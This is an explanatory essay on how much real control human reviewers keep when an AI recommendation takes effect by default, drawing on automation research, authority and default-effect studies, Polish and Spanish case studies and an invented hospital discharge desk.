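# Human override when AI recommendations are the default action

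## What changes when an AI recommendation takes effect unless someone objects

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend which applicant to interview, whether to grant a loan, or what care a patient should get after leaving hospital. In some workflows, a person must act on the recommendation before it takes effect, while in others it takes effect automatically at a set time unless someone steps in first. The *default action* is what happens to a case if nobody intervenes. A *reviewer* is the person who may accept, change or reject the AI's recommendation, and an *override* is a reviewer's act that replaces or stops the recommended action. *Decision authority* is the power to settle the outcome.

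Reviewers usually have the formal authority to override AI recommendations, but they may have less control in practice. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, a technology executive, describes a recruiter who works from an AI-generated shortlist and a procurement director who works from a ranked list of suppliers. Both approve the final decision, but the software has already chosen and ordered the options they see. Bader's piece is commentary and does not measure how much control such people lose.

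### From advice to default

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) orders ways of making a decision by how much the outcome depends on an algorithm. In the first, people decide without an algorithm. In the second, they receive only a prediction, such as a risk score. In the third, they also receive a recommendation. In the fourth, the algorithm decides and nobody exercises any discretion.

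Predictions and recommendations are easy to confuse because people call both "the algorithm". Albright studied bail decisions in the US state of Kentucky. Before June 2011, judges there could see a prediction of how likely a defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. A new policy then added a recommendation to set no money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, but the recommendation included a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which a prediction does not. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

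Kentucky's judges still had to make a decision in each case. In another arrangement, which falls between an algorithm that recommends and one that decides, the recommendation takes effect unless someone stops it.

| Setting | What the person receives | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | The case file | The case waits |
| Prediction only | The file and a score | The case waits |
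| Prediction with a recommendation | The file, a score and a suggested action | The case waits |
| Recommendation as default action | The same, and a deadline | The suggested action takes effect |
| Algorithm decides | At most a notice | The algorithm's action takes effect |

Engineers have known for decades about systems that act unless someone objects. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a ten-step list by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a machine that offers no help to one that acts regardless of its supervisor. At step three the machine narrows the possible actions to a few, and at step four it suggests one. At step five it carries out the suggestion if the supervisor approves. At step six it gives the supervisor a limited time to veto before it acts. The screen may look identical and the advice may be equally good at steps five and six,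 but if the supervisor doesn't respond, the machine does nothing at step five and goes ahead at step six.

Aviation researchers call step five management by consent and step six management by exception. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. About 78 per cent of the pilots had at some point been surprised by what their automation did. A busy office meets the first two of those conditions, but not the third when its cases concern health, liberty or income.

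Objecting in time is difficult. Dekker and Woods had working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers resolve simulated incidents together under the rules of a planned system. In that system, aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Intervening early was hard to justify because it reduced the flow of traffic, and it also added to the controllers' workload. Intervening late meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse. Software that flagged trouble did not solve the problem, because its alarm threshold was typically set too early or too late.

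### An invented example: the discharge desk

In a hypothetical hospital, a discharge desk arranges care for patients who are about to go home. It handles 10,000 cases a year, or about 27 a day if it is open all year, and chooses from ten aftercare plans. For each patient, an AI system shows three of these plans and preselects one of them. The preselected plan takes effect at 5 p.m. unless a nurse has changed it.

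The AI at the invented desk combines several of Sheridan's steps. It narrows ten plans to three, suggests one, and acts on it unless someone objects within a limited time. Timing matters here much as it did for the controllers. A nurse who checks the suggestion at noon may not yet have the afternoon's test results, but waiting until a quarter to five leaves only fifteen minutes to object.

The nurse's role in this arrangement depends on whether the nurse can change the outcome and what options remain to choose from. The two can vary independently. A nurse might be able to swap plans with a single click but never learn that a fourth plan, better suited to the patient, exists. Or all ten plans might be on the screen while the nurse has no time to read any of them.

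### Four powers a reviewer may have

"Human approval" can refer to different powers. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI, treats authority as specific to each action, so a person may be allowed to approve something but not to redirect it, stop it or pass it to someone else. Four powers matter most in a default workflow.

The power to **approve** adds the least, because the recommended action will happen anyway. At the invented desk, the patient gets the same plan whether the nurse clicks "approve" at three o'clock or goes home then without responding. The click may still matter later, when someone asks who was responsible.

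The power to **reject** lets a person stop the recommended action, but its value depends on what happens next. If rejecting a plan at the invented desk leaves the patient with no aftercare, or with another night in a hospital bed, a nurse with moderate doubts has good reason to let the plan stand.

A reviewer with the power to **modify** can change the recommended action or replace it with another the AI has shown. The nurse could move a home visit from the second week to the second day, or choose one of the other two plans on the screen.

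The power to **choose an action nobody proposed** lets a person pick one of the seven plans that the AI left out, or something that fits none of the ten. It is also the easiest power to lose without noticing, since nobody has to forbid it. It can disappear because the menu has no entry for it, or because a nurse who joined after the software arrived has only ever seen three plans at a time.

A person can have some of these powers without the others. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) illustrates degrees of automation with a model that classes a patient as ineligible for emergency care. In one version, the system bars the patient automatically. In another, the model's output is the same, but it goes to a nurse, who approves or overrides every result before anything happens. Because the result is either yes or no, being able to reverse it gives the nurse control over nearly the whole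 decision. If there were ten possible plans, a nurse who could only approve or override the model's choice would have no control over most of the decision.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must pick one of several projects, and the superior may overrule the subordinate at any time. Both must spend effort to learn what the projects are worth, and either may fail to find out.

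A superior who has learned the projects' worth picks the best one, whatever the subordinate proposed. A superior who has not learned it accepts the proposal. In that case the subordinate has real authority, although the rules give the subordinate none. In symbols, the superior's expected gain is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of learning

where E is the chance that the superior is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is, and B is the gain from the superior's best project. The term α, which lies between zero and one, stands for how well the subordinate's favourite project serves the superior on average.

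The formula shows why it can be sensible to approve a proposal without studying it. Some projects in the model are very bad, and an uninformed superior who overrules the proposal and picks blindly might choose one of them, while the proposal is worth something as long as α is above zero. The formula also shows how a superior can lose real authority without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes. A superior with too many matters to decide learns little about each and ends up endorsing many poor proposals. If the nurses at the invented discharge desk have time to study one case in five, they hold real authority in 2,000 cases a year. In the other 8,000 the AI's preselection stands, and the patients' outcomes depend on how much information the AI has and how closely its target matches what the patients need.

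Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in firms, where a subordinate has private interests, such as an easier job or a better career. Their logic also applies to an AI system that has no such interests but has a target somebody else set. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies their distinction between formal and real authority to commercial language models and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

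The invented desk differs from the 1997 model in two ways, and both weaken the reviewer. In the model, an informed superior knows the value of every project, but a nurse who carefully studies the three plans on the screen still knows nothing about the other seven. The superior must also accept a proposal before anything happens, whereas at the desk the recommendation takes effect when time runs out unless the nurse objects.

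### What effective oversight requires

A person's presence in the workflow is therefore weak evidence of control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is *effective* to the extent that it achieves a "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". A log full of approvals doesn't show that oversight is effective, because effectiveness depends on what happens to the people affected.

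Intervention here includes correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating it, and retraining or redesigning the system. The overseer must understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work which holds that an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which a badly tired person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. Faas and colleagues also had groups of experts oversee an AI that graded student tests. Each participant received 82 answers and 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

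Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* similarly treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate.

### How strongly defaults pull

Psychologists and economists studied defaults long before AI systems set them. The classic example compares a form that asks people to tick a box if they want to be organ donors with one that asks them to tick it if they do not. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets (73,675 participants) that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval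 0.53 to 0.83). In yes-or-no choices, the difference averaged about 27 percentage points.

The results varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people took them as advice from whoever designed the choice, or as the existing state of affairs. The effort needed to switch made no measurable difference, though Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that the studies hardly varied it. That effort does vary in real systems. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement.

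These numbers may not carry over to a hospital, for two reasons. First, the wider research on nudges, meaning changes to how a choice is presented, is in dispute. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) recounts how one meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations and two reanalyses, after correcting for unpublished results, put it near zero. The article objects to both figures because effects vary too much between studies for any average to predict a particular case. Second, most people in the default studies chose for themselves, as consumers, savers or patients. A nurse chooses for someone else, has professional training and answers to an employer, and so might resist a default more or rely on it more. The 27-point figure is therefore a reason to measure the effect at each desk, but it does not predict the result.

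### The case for defaults

Every workflow has a default action, whether or not anybody chose it. If the invented desk switched its AI off, a patient whose nurse had no time to make a plan by 5 p.m. would go home without one or stay in bed another night. A preselected plan that suits most patients is very likely better than either. It is also quick, and it gives similar patients the same starting point even if they see different nurses on different days.

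The AI's choice may also be better than the one a person would make alone. Albright lists several studies, including some on bail and medical decisions, in which algorithms alone outperformed human decision-makers. Those studies didn't test AI defaults that people review, so they don't show how well such a system would perform. They do show that more human discretion doesn't always lead to better decisions.

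Park adds that AI support can be worth having even when it is imperfectly accurate, because attention and expertise are scarce. It can sort incoming cases, condense long files, let managers test their reasoning, and suggest actions that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find. Such suggestions can widen the options a person considers, contrary to the worry about narrowing. A nurse who usually uses two of the ten plans may consider more of them once the AI shows three.

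Aghion and Tirole reach a related conclusion about delegation in general. Giving up some control can benefit an overloaded superior because it reduces their workload and gives the subordinate more reason to find things out. Only the reduction in workload carries over directly to software, but at 27 cases a day it is considerable.

Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can also introduce errors and biases. In the most demanding form of effectiveness they describe, people correct faulty outputs and leave sound ones alone well enough that the person and the AI do better together than either would separately. If a nurse at the invented desk replaces a good plan with a worse one, she has changed the outcome, but the patient would have been better off if the time to object had run out.

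## Tracing who can change the outcome, and what it takes

Nobody can judge whether a reviewer's overrides do more good than harm without knowing which overrides the workflow allows. Policy documents may not show this, because the software may have no button for a permitted change, a colleague may have to agree first, or an overnight update may restore the original recommendation. A designer or auditor can find out by mapping the workflow in a table, with one row for each step from the first data entry to the moment the outcome reaches the person concerned, and asking the same questions of every row.

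### Seven questions for each step

Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask what decision options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability come with the role. A workflow whose recommendation is the default action calls for more specific questions:

1. What happens if nobody acts? Record the consequence for the person, such as "home visits begin on Thursday", and not a status such as "approved".
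2. Who may reject the result, and who may modify it? Different people may hold these two powers.
3. In which direction may they change it? Some rules let a reviewer raise a risk level but not lower it, or add help but not remove it.
4. Whose permission do they need? A reviewer may have to explain the change, notify someone, or wait for consent.
5. How much time do they have? The clock should start when the reviewer has the information needed to judge, which may be hours after the case appears on the screen.
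6. Can anyone undo the act? This applies to the override and also to the default action. Staff can cancel a home visit, but they may not be able to recover a place in a rehabilitation clinic once another patient has it.
7. Does a later system restore the recommendation? A nightly update, a periodic reassessment or another program further down the line may overwrite what the reviewer did.

A manual describes how the workflow should run, so the answers need checking against real cases. One way is to take several closed cases and work back from what each person received to every point at which someone could have changed the outcome. The next step is to make each permitted change on a test record and check it again a day later. Reviewers can also show how they would make the change, which reveals where it takes a phone call, a form or a favour. If the rules and the practice differ, the map should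 include both.

The rows should begin well before the reviewer opens the case, with the people who chose the possible actions, the data the AI uses, and the score at which the recommendation changes. These people may change more outcomes than any reviewer.

### Why the power to refuse may be weak

Many maps will have a cell that reads "the reviewer may reject". That power is weaker when rejection leads to a bad outcome. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much weaker for local referendums on public spending, which 22 US states then required for school taxes and budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback amount, which the law usually fixes in advance and which may be last year's budget or nothing.

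In the model, the official wants the largest budget that will pass. Each voter has an ideal amount and likes a budget less the further it is above or below that amount. A voter approves any proposal that is at least as good as the fallback, so the official only has to offer a majority something no worse than the fallback. The worse the fallback, the larger the budget the official can get. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one. But if a new bridge is worth building at all, the condition of the old one should not affect the size of the new one.

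The same reasoning applies to a nurse at the invented discharge desk who can only accept or refuse. Suppose the nurse thinks a patient needs 20 days of home care, and considers a day too many as bad as a day too few. If refusal would leave the patient with 5 days, which is 15 too few, the nurse will accept any recommendation within 15 days of 20, from 5 to 35. If refusal would leave 18 days, the nurse will accept only 18 to 22. If the nurse can amend the recommendation, the patient gets 20 days regardless of what the AI recommended or what refusal would have left.

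In general, if the nurse's ideal is *x* days and refusal leaves *r* days, with *r* smaller than *x*, the nurse accepts anything from *r* to 2*x* − *r* days. That range is 2(*x* − *r*) days wide, which is 30 days in the first case and 4 in the second. Its width is zero when refusal leaves exactly the number of days the nurse wants.

These figures hold only if the nurse minds both kinds of error equally. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume this about their voters. If the nurse thinks a missing day does twice as much harm as a surplus one, a fallback of 5 days makes anything up to 50 days acceptable. The more a nurse fears giving too little care, the more surplus days the nurse will accept to avoid a low fallback.

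Where the outcome falls within the range depends on the AI's target. The official in the model wants more spending, so voters end up with too much. If a hospital or insurer had set the AI at the desk to keep costs down, it would recommend too few days instead, and a recommendation of 6 days would stand because refusing it leaves 5. Showing several plans doesn't necessarily help. If the screen offers plans of 8, 10 and 12 days, the nurse can choose freely among them and will choose 12, but the patient will still be 8 days short.

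An organisation can strengthen reviewers' power to refuse, without giving them any new power, by improving what happens after a refusal. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar point about zero-base budgeting, a reform that would make public programmes justify their whole budget again every few years. In their model, the reform can raise the spending its supporters hoped to cut, because legislators who value a programme will approve a generous budget to keep it from falling to zero. When a nurse refuses an AI recommendation, the case could fall back on a plan the patient's doctor had chosen at admission. If that plan were close to what the nurse wanted, the nurse would let few bad recommendations stand.

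Romer and Rosenthal's 1978 article is theoretical. They proposed a test in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on a figure from 1916, but reported no results. They also assume that the official knows exactly what voters want and takes full advantage of it. An AI system that predicts suitable care does not bargain with nurses like this. The range from 5 to 35 days therefore describes which recommendations a nurse would not override, and many recommendations will be close to 20 days anyway.

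The map should record two outcomes that are easy to confuse: the preselected plan, which the patient gets if the nurse at the desk does nothing, and the fallback, which the patient gets if the nurse refuses that plan. A workflow can have a sensible default action but a terrible fallback, which makes a "reject" button of little use to the reviewer.

### Poland: small corrections and large recalibrations

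From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. In *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) reconstructed how the tool worked by comparing it with the law, reading internal ministry documents and interviewing people who had helped develop it or draft the legislation. The tool was a simple points system without machine learning, but it raises the same questions about control as a more advanced tool.

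A caseworker interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, using a tool with 24 questions. The tool took eight answers from existing records, and the caseworker picked the other 16 from fixed lists. The software gave each answer 0 to 8 points, weighted and added up the points, compared the total with cut-off values and recommended a profile.

The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. People in profile II had access to the widest range, including training, counselling and subsidised jobs. People in profile I could use job placement and, with a justification, some of the other services. People in profile III lost access to all the regular programmes and could use only certain optional or outsourced schemes, which hardly existed in practice.

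Caseworkers made the final choice of profile and had to justify it only when they departed from the recommendation. They corrected fewer than 4 per cent of profiles, a figure Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur take from an earlier study of the same tool, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*. The unemployed could not appeal against their profile, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

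The low figure is hard to read as approval. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), an official evaluation found that 44 per cent of job-centre staff considered the tool useless in their everyday work. (AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* applies the same percentage to job centres, not staff.) *Profiling the unemployed*, a 2018 article from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes rules that made a profile difficult to change. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish tool, concludes that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how well front-line staff can oversee such a system.

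The figure also leaves out cases where caseworkers chose the answers they entered so that the software would produce the profile they wanted. HIIG's article describes clerks who treated the computer as the final judge, others who used it as one part of a broader assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A caseworker who adjusted the answers changed the outcome, but the records would show that the caseworker accepted the recommendation. Data entry needs its own row in the map because a map that starts at the recommendation misses these changes.

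Officials at the labour ministry had far more influence than any caseworker. They adjusted the formula until it divided people in proportions they had chosen beforehand, with 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others. Later they quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent. Their own documents estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. One recalibration could thus move more people than caseworkers did with all their corrections. (The actual shares turned out differently, at 2, 65 and 33 per cent for profiles I, II and III in the figures HIIG published.)

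The ministry had a reason to act through software. Job centres belonged to local governments, so it could not tell them directly how to distribute help, but it could propose laws and supply the computer system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that most choices about the algorithm were made before parliament passed the law it was meant to carry out. The law called for help "appropriate" to a person's "needs" and left caseworkers to weigh the circumstances, but the software replaced that judgement with points and cut-offs.

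Even a successful correction had a limited effect. Moving someone from profile III to profile II changed which programmes that person could apply for, but getting a place depended on funding. In 2011, before the tool existed, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received a place in any of these programmes. A complete map would have another row for the allocation of places, which different people control.

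Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the types of personal data the system used should have been set out in statute, and the government withdrew the system the following year.

### Spain: officers may raise a risk level but not lower it

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer another attack. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. Each level has protective measures that the police must apply. If the officer does nothing further, the automatic level stands.

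The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a protocol from Spain's interior ministry that took effect on 30 June 2025. It sets four risk levels: low, medium, high and extreme. At the end of an assessment, officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover and think the woman needs better protection. They have no corresponding power to lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, describes the same restriction in an earlier version with five levels.

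An override that works in only one direction limits the harm a reviewer can do. An officer who misjudges a case can give a woman more protection than she needs, but cannot take away protection the system has assigned. This also means officers cannot correct a level that is too high, which takes police time away from other cases. The restriction is easy to defend here because a level that is too low may lead to a death. Officers can still raise the level in most cases, since 87 per cent of active cases in 2021 were in the two lowest levels, according to the official statistics that Eticas reproduces.

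The balance is less clear at a discharge desk. Suppose a nurse wants a patient to have 20 days of home care. The nurse can lengthen the AI's recommended plan but not shorten it, and if the nurse refuses the plan, the patient gets 5 days. If the AI recommends 12 days, the nurse can extend the plan to 20. If it recommends 30, the nurse must either accept 10 days too many or refuse and leave the patient 15 days short, so the nurse will accept the plan. Too much home care is seldom dangerous, but it uses up visits another patient may need.

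Eticas reports that officers kept the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases. This widely repeated figure comes from a 2014 thesis, written before the major revisions of 2019 and 2025. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, cites it again when discussing the new system, but it can't show how officers behave under the new rules. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that "we don't have good answers" about how police officers and others use the tool.

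Sanz Gallardo cites a count of 247 women murdered after a police assessment, 55 of whom had been rated at low or negligible risk. A higher risk level might have brought those women stronger protection, and officers are allowed to raise the level but not lower it. It is not clear from the count how many of the officers had information that would have justified raising it.

#### How long an override lasts

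The Spanish protocol is also unusually clear about time and restoration. Officers must complete a first assessment before the woman leaves the police station, and protective measures start at once. Officers can then redo the questionnaire as new information comes in, but must settle the final version within 72 hours. The woman therefore has some protection while the review continues. This is better than making a person wait for the reviewer, or leaving the reviewer with no influence once the measures begin.

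An officer's decision to raise the risk level may last only until the next reassessment, when the system assigns a new level. For cases at medium risk or above, the first reassessment must take place within 15 days. If nothing new happens, later ones follow within 72 hours for extreme risk, seven days for high risk and 30 days for medium risk. Officers may raise the new level too, but the rule does not carry the earlier increase forward, so an officer who raised a case from medium to high may have to do so again.

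Reassessing makes sense because danger changes, and an increase that nobody reviewed would tie up protection long after the need had passed. But unless an officer renews the increase, the level returns to the automatic one. If a different officer handles the reassessment, the reason for the first increase needs to be visible in the file. The protocol has police report a reassessment individually to the judge and prosecutor only when the level has gone up, so a fall attracts less outside attention.

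#### What officers can change besides the level

Officers have some powers beyond those in the rule about levels. They adapt the mandatory measures to the circumstances of the case and may add others they consider useful. They can also close a low-risk case, which ends direct police monitoring, but only if no criminal court measures are in force and the officer judges that the objective conditions for another attack are clearly absent. Police must also have contacted the woman at least once and reassessed the risk after the first court decision. If the case reached medium risk or higher in the previous three months, it first goes through a supervision period of at least three months.

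So an officer who cannot lower a level may still, under these conditions, end the protection. A separate row for closing the case shows this power, and also where an officer's mistake could do the most damage. A map with only a "risk level" row would show just the officer's power to raise the level.

Sanz Gallardo argues that the automatic level works as a "pre-decision" because the system has already tied it to a set of police measures, and because it influences how officers read the rest of the case. The first reason follows directly from the protocol. The second is plausible, but Sanz Gallardo does not measure it. Sanz Gallardo also credits the 2025 reform with widening human judgement, through more contextual information in interviews and personal protection plans. These changes may help officers notice that a level is wrong, but they do not expand what officers are allowed to do about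 it.

### Whose permission an override needs

The permission column of a map shows whether a reviewer can act alone or must give a reason, inform someone, or wait until someone agrees. Polish caseworkers had to give a reason. The Spanish rule on raising a risk level names no superior who must consent, but it does not guarantee that the officer can give the woman the protection the higher level requires. If the required measures exceed the officer's authority or resources, the officer must record the problem in the system and inform those who control staff and equipment, who in effect decide whether there are enough police to carry out the measures.

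Requiring a second person's consent to an override can be sensible, because that person may stop the reviewer from replacing a good recommendation with a bad one, and may know about a shortage or a risk the reviewer has not seen. But in a default workflow, the deadline may keep running while the reviewer waits. If it does and the supervisor never answers, the AI's recommendation takes effect, just as it would if the supervisor had refused.

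The map should therefore record what happens to the case between the request and the answer. An organisation can pause the deadline when a reviewer asks for consent. It can also let the override take effect immediately and have the supervisor check it afterwards, which works if someone can still reverse the change. Or it can require consent in one direction only. At the invented desk, a nurse could lengthen care alone but would need a colleague's agreement to shorten it. This would keep much of the Spanish rule's protection while leaving a way to correct a plan that is too generous.

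Needing permission can also shorten the time a reviewer has. If a senior nurse must approve any plan the AI did not show, and that nurse goes home at 4 p.m., the reviewer has until 4 p.m. at the latest to get such a plan approved, even though the screen shows a 5 p.m. deadline. If a test result arrives at 3:30 p.m., the reviewer has thirty minutes to notice it, find another plan, request approval and get an answer.

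### The finished map of the discharge desk

The table at the end of this section applies the seven questions to the invented desk, using invented times, permissions and lengths of care. Refusing all three plans leaves the patient with five days of standard home care. A senior nurse, who works from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m., must agree before anyone can use one of the seven hidden plans. At 5 p.m. the system sends the order to a home-care company, which accepts changes until 8 a.m. the next day. If a patient's discharge is postponed, the AI recalculates at 6 a.m. and preselects a plan again.

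One patient's case shows how the rules in the map combine. At half past four, a nurse receives a test result and concludes that the patient needs 20 days of care. The screen shows plans of 8, 10 and 12 days, with the 10-day plan preselected. The hidden plans include one of 20 days, but the senior nurse has left. Refusing would leave the patient with 5 days. The best the nurse can do alone is choose the 12-day plan.

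The order goes out at five in the afternoon, 15 hours before the company's deadline for changes at eight the next morning. In practice, staff can change it only in the last hour, after the senior nurse arrives at seven, and only if the nurse has left a message. If the discharge is postponed, even the choice of 12 days disappears at six in the morning, and the 10-day plan may be back on the screen before anyone on the day shift arrives.

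The nurse could also alter the patient's data until the AI recommended a longer plan, as the Polish caseworkers did. The patient might then get the right care, but the medical record that other staff rely on would contain a false entry, and the log would show that the nurse agreed with the AI. If a map shows that entering false data is the easiest way to get a good outcome, the permitted routes are too restrictive.

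| Step | If nobody acts | Who may change it, and how | Permission | Time allowed | Undone or restored later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers set the AI's target and the list of ten plans | The existing settings continue | Managers, in any direction; nurses have no say | Medical director | Yearly review | Managers can reverse it at the next review |
| Ward staff enter the patient's data | The AI uses whatever the record contains | Ward staff and the nurse can correct any entry | None | Until 5 p.m. | Corrections stay in the record |
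| The AI reduces ten plans to three | Seven plans stay hidden | The nurse can request a hidden plan, longer or shorter | Senior nurse | Until 4 p.m. | The AI discards the choice if discharge is postponed |
| The AI preselects one of the three | The preselected plan stands | The nurse can switch to either of the other two | None | Until 5 p.m. | The AI discards the choice if discharge is postponed |
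| The nurse considers refusing all three | The preselected plan stands | The nurse can refuse; the patient then gets five days of home care | None | Until 5 p.m. | The nurse can withdraw the refusal until 5 p.m. |
| The system sends the order at 5 p.m. | The company schedules the care | Staff can cancel or change the order | Senior nurse | Until 8 a.m.; in practice from 7 to 8 a.m. | No changes after 8 a.m. |
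| The AI recalculates at 6 a.m. if discharge is postponed | A new preselection replaces the nurse's choice | The nurse can make the same change again | As for the original change | Until 4 or 5 p.m. | The AI recalculates every morning until the patient leaves |

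## Why reviewers let a recommendation stand

A reviewer may have every permission in the map and still leave nearly all recommendations alone. Suppose the nurses at the invented discharge desk do this. They may sensibly change their minds because the AI's plans reflect something in the patient's record that they missed. They may still prefer another plan but accept the AI's because switching takes effort and could bring blame if the patient gets worse. Or they may be unable to judge the plans, because they have no time to read the file or because years of accepting preselected plans have left them out of practice.

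The log records an accepted plan whatever the nurses' reason for accepting it. If they accept because the AI informs them, a high acceptance rate is a good sign. If they accept to avoid blame, patients lose the benefit of what the nurses know about them. If they accept because they cannot judge the recommendations, giving them more authority will not help.

### How a penalty changes the decision

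*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the effects of information and cost together. In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant before trial, and a risky one, such as releasing them. The risky action is better if the outcome turns out good, and otherwise the safe one is.

To fit the invented desk to this model, suppose it has only two plans. Intensive home care is the safe action and a light plan is the risky one. Giving intensive care to a patient who would have recovered anyway costs c_I. Giving the light plan to a patient who then gets worse costs c_II. Let *p* be the nurse's estimate, after seeing the recommendation, of the chance that the patient will get worse without intensive care. On average the light plan costs *p* × c_II and the intensive plan costs (1 − *p*) × c_I. The two are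 equal when

*p* = c_I / (c_I + c_II)

A nurse who considers only c_I and c_II chooses the light plan when *p* is at or below this threshold. If c_I is 1 and c_II is 3, the threshold is 0.25.

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a penalty for a reviewer who goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. If the AI recommended the safe action, the penalty adds to the loss from a mistaken risky action. With a penalty of 6, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 6), or 0.10. If the AI recommended the risky action, the penalty adds to the loss from an unnecessary safe action. With a penalty of 2, the threshold rises to (1 + 2) / (1 + 3 + 2), or 0.50.

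| Situation | Threshold | Patient with a 0.2 chance of getting worse | Patient with a 0.4 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.25 | Light plan | Intensive plan |
| AI recommends the safe action, penalty 6 | 0.10 | Intensive plan | Intensive plan |
| AI recommends the risky action, penalty 2 | 0.50 | Light plan | Light plan |

With these penalties, every patient whose chance lies between 0.10 and 0.50 gets whatever the AI recommends. For the patient at 0.2, the light plan is better because its average penalty is 0.6, against 0.8 for the intensive plan. But if the AI recommends intensive care, the nurse's average penalty for choosing the light plan rises to 0.2 × 9, or 1.8, so the nurse lets the recommendation stand. The patient at 0.4 should get intensive care, which has an average penalty of 0.6, against 1.2 for the light plan. But if the AI recommends the light plan, the nurse's average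 penalty for choosing intensive care rises to 0.6 × 3, also 1.8, so the nurse accepts the recommendation and the patient goes home with too little help.

The penalty applies only when an override proves wrong, so a nurse who is certain doesn't expect to be penalized. It influences nurses most when they are in doubt, which is when a second opinion could be most useful.

### When the penalty outweighs the information

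In this model, a recommendation improves decisions by changing the reviewer's estimate of the risk but worsens them by changing the threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the reviewer and the machine each get one number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The reviewer is never shown the machine's number, only its recommendation, which is to take the risky action if that number is at most one half and the safe action otherwise.

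With the same costs of 1 and 3, a reviewer who gets no recommendation takes the risky action when their own number is at most 0.25, and mistakes cost an average of 0.375 per case. With a recommendation and no penalty, that limit becomes 0.125 after a safe recommendation and 0.625 after a risky one, and the average cost halves to about 0.19. Adding the penalties of 6 and 2 moves the limits further apart, to 0.05 and 0.75, and raises the average cost to 0.23. The reviewer still does better than alone, but the penalties cancel nearly a quarter of the improvement. They also reduce overrides from 25 to 15 per cent of cases, although the AI is no more accurate.

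The harm from the penalty can also outweigh the benefit of the information. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. An extreme example would be an AI that recommended plans at random. The nurse would learn nothing from it about the patients at 0.2 and 0.4, but fear of the penalty could still change both patients' plans. Without a penalty, a reviewer who understood that the recommendations were random would ignore them and decide as well as they would without the AI.

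### Where the penalty comes from

McLaughlin and Spiess point out that bad outcomes attract scrutiny and that a decision against a recommendation is harder to defend afterwards, so the model does not require a formal punishment. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice. A manager whose new employee performs badly can explain the choice more easily if the algorithm also favoured that candidate.

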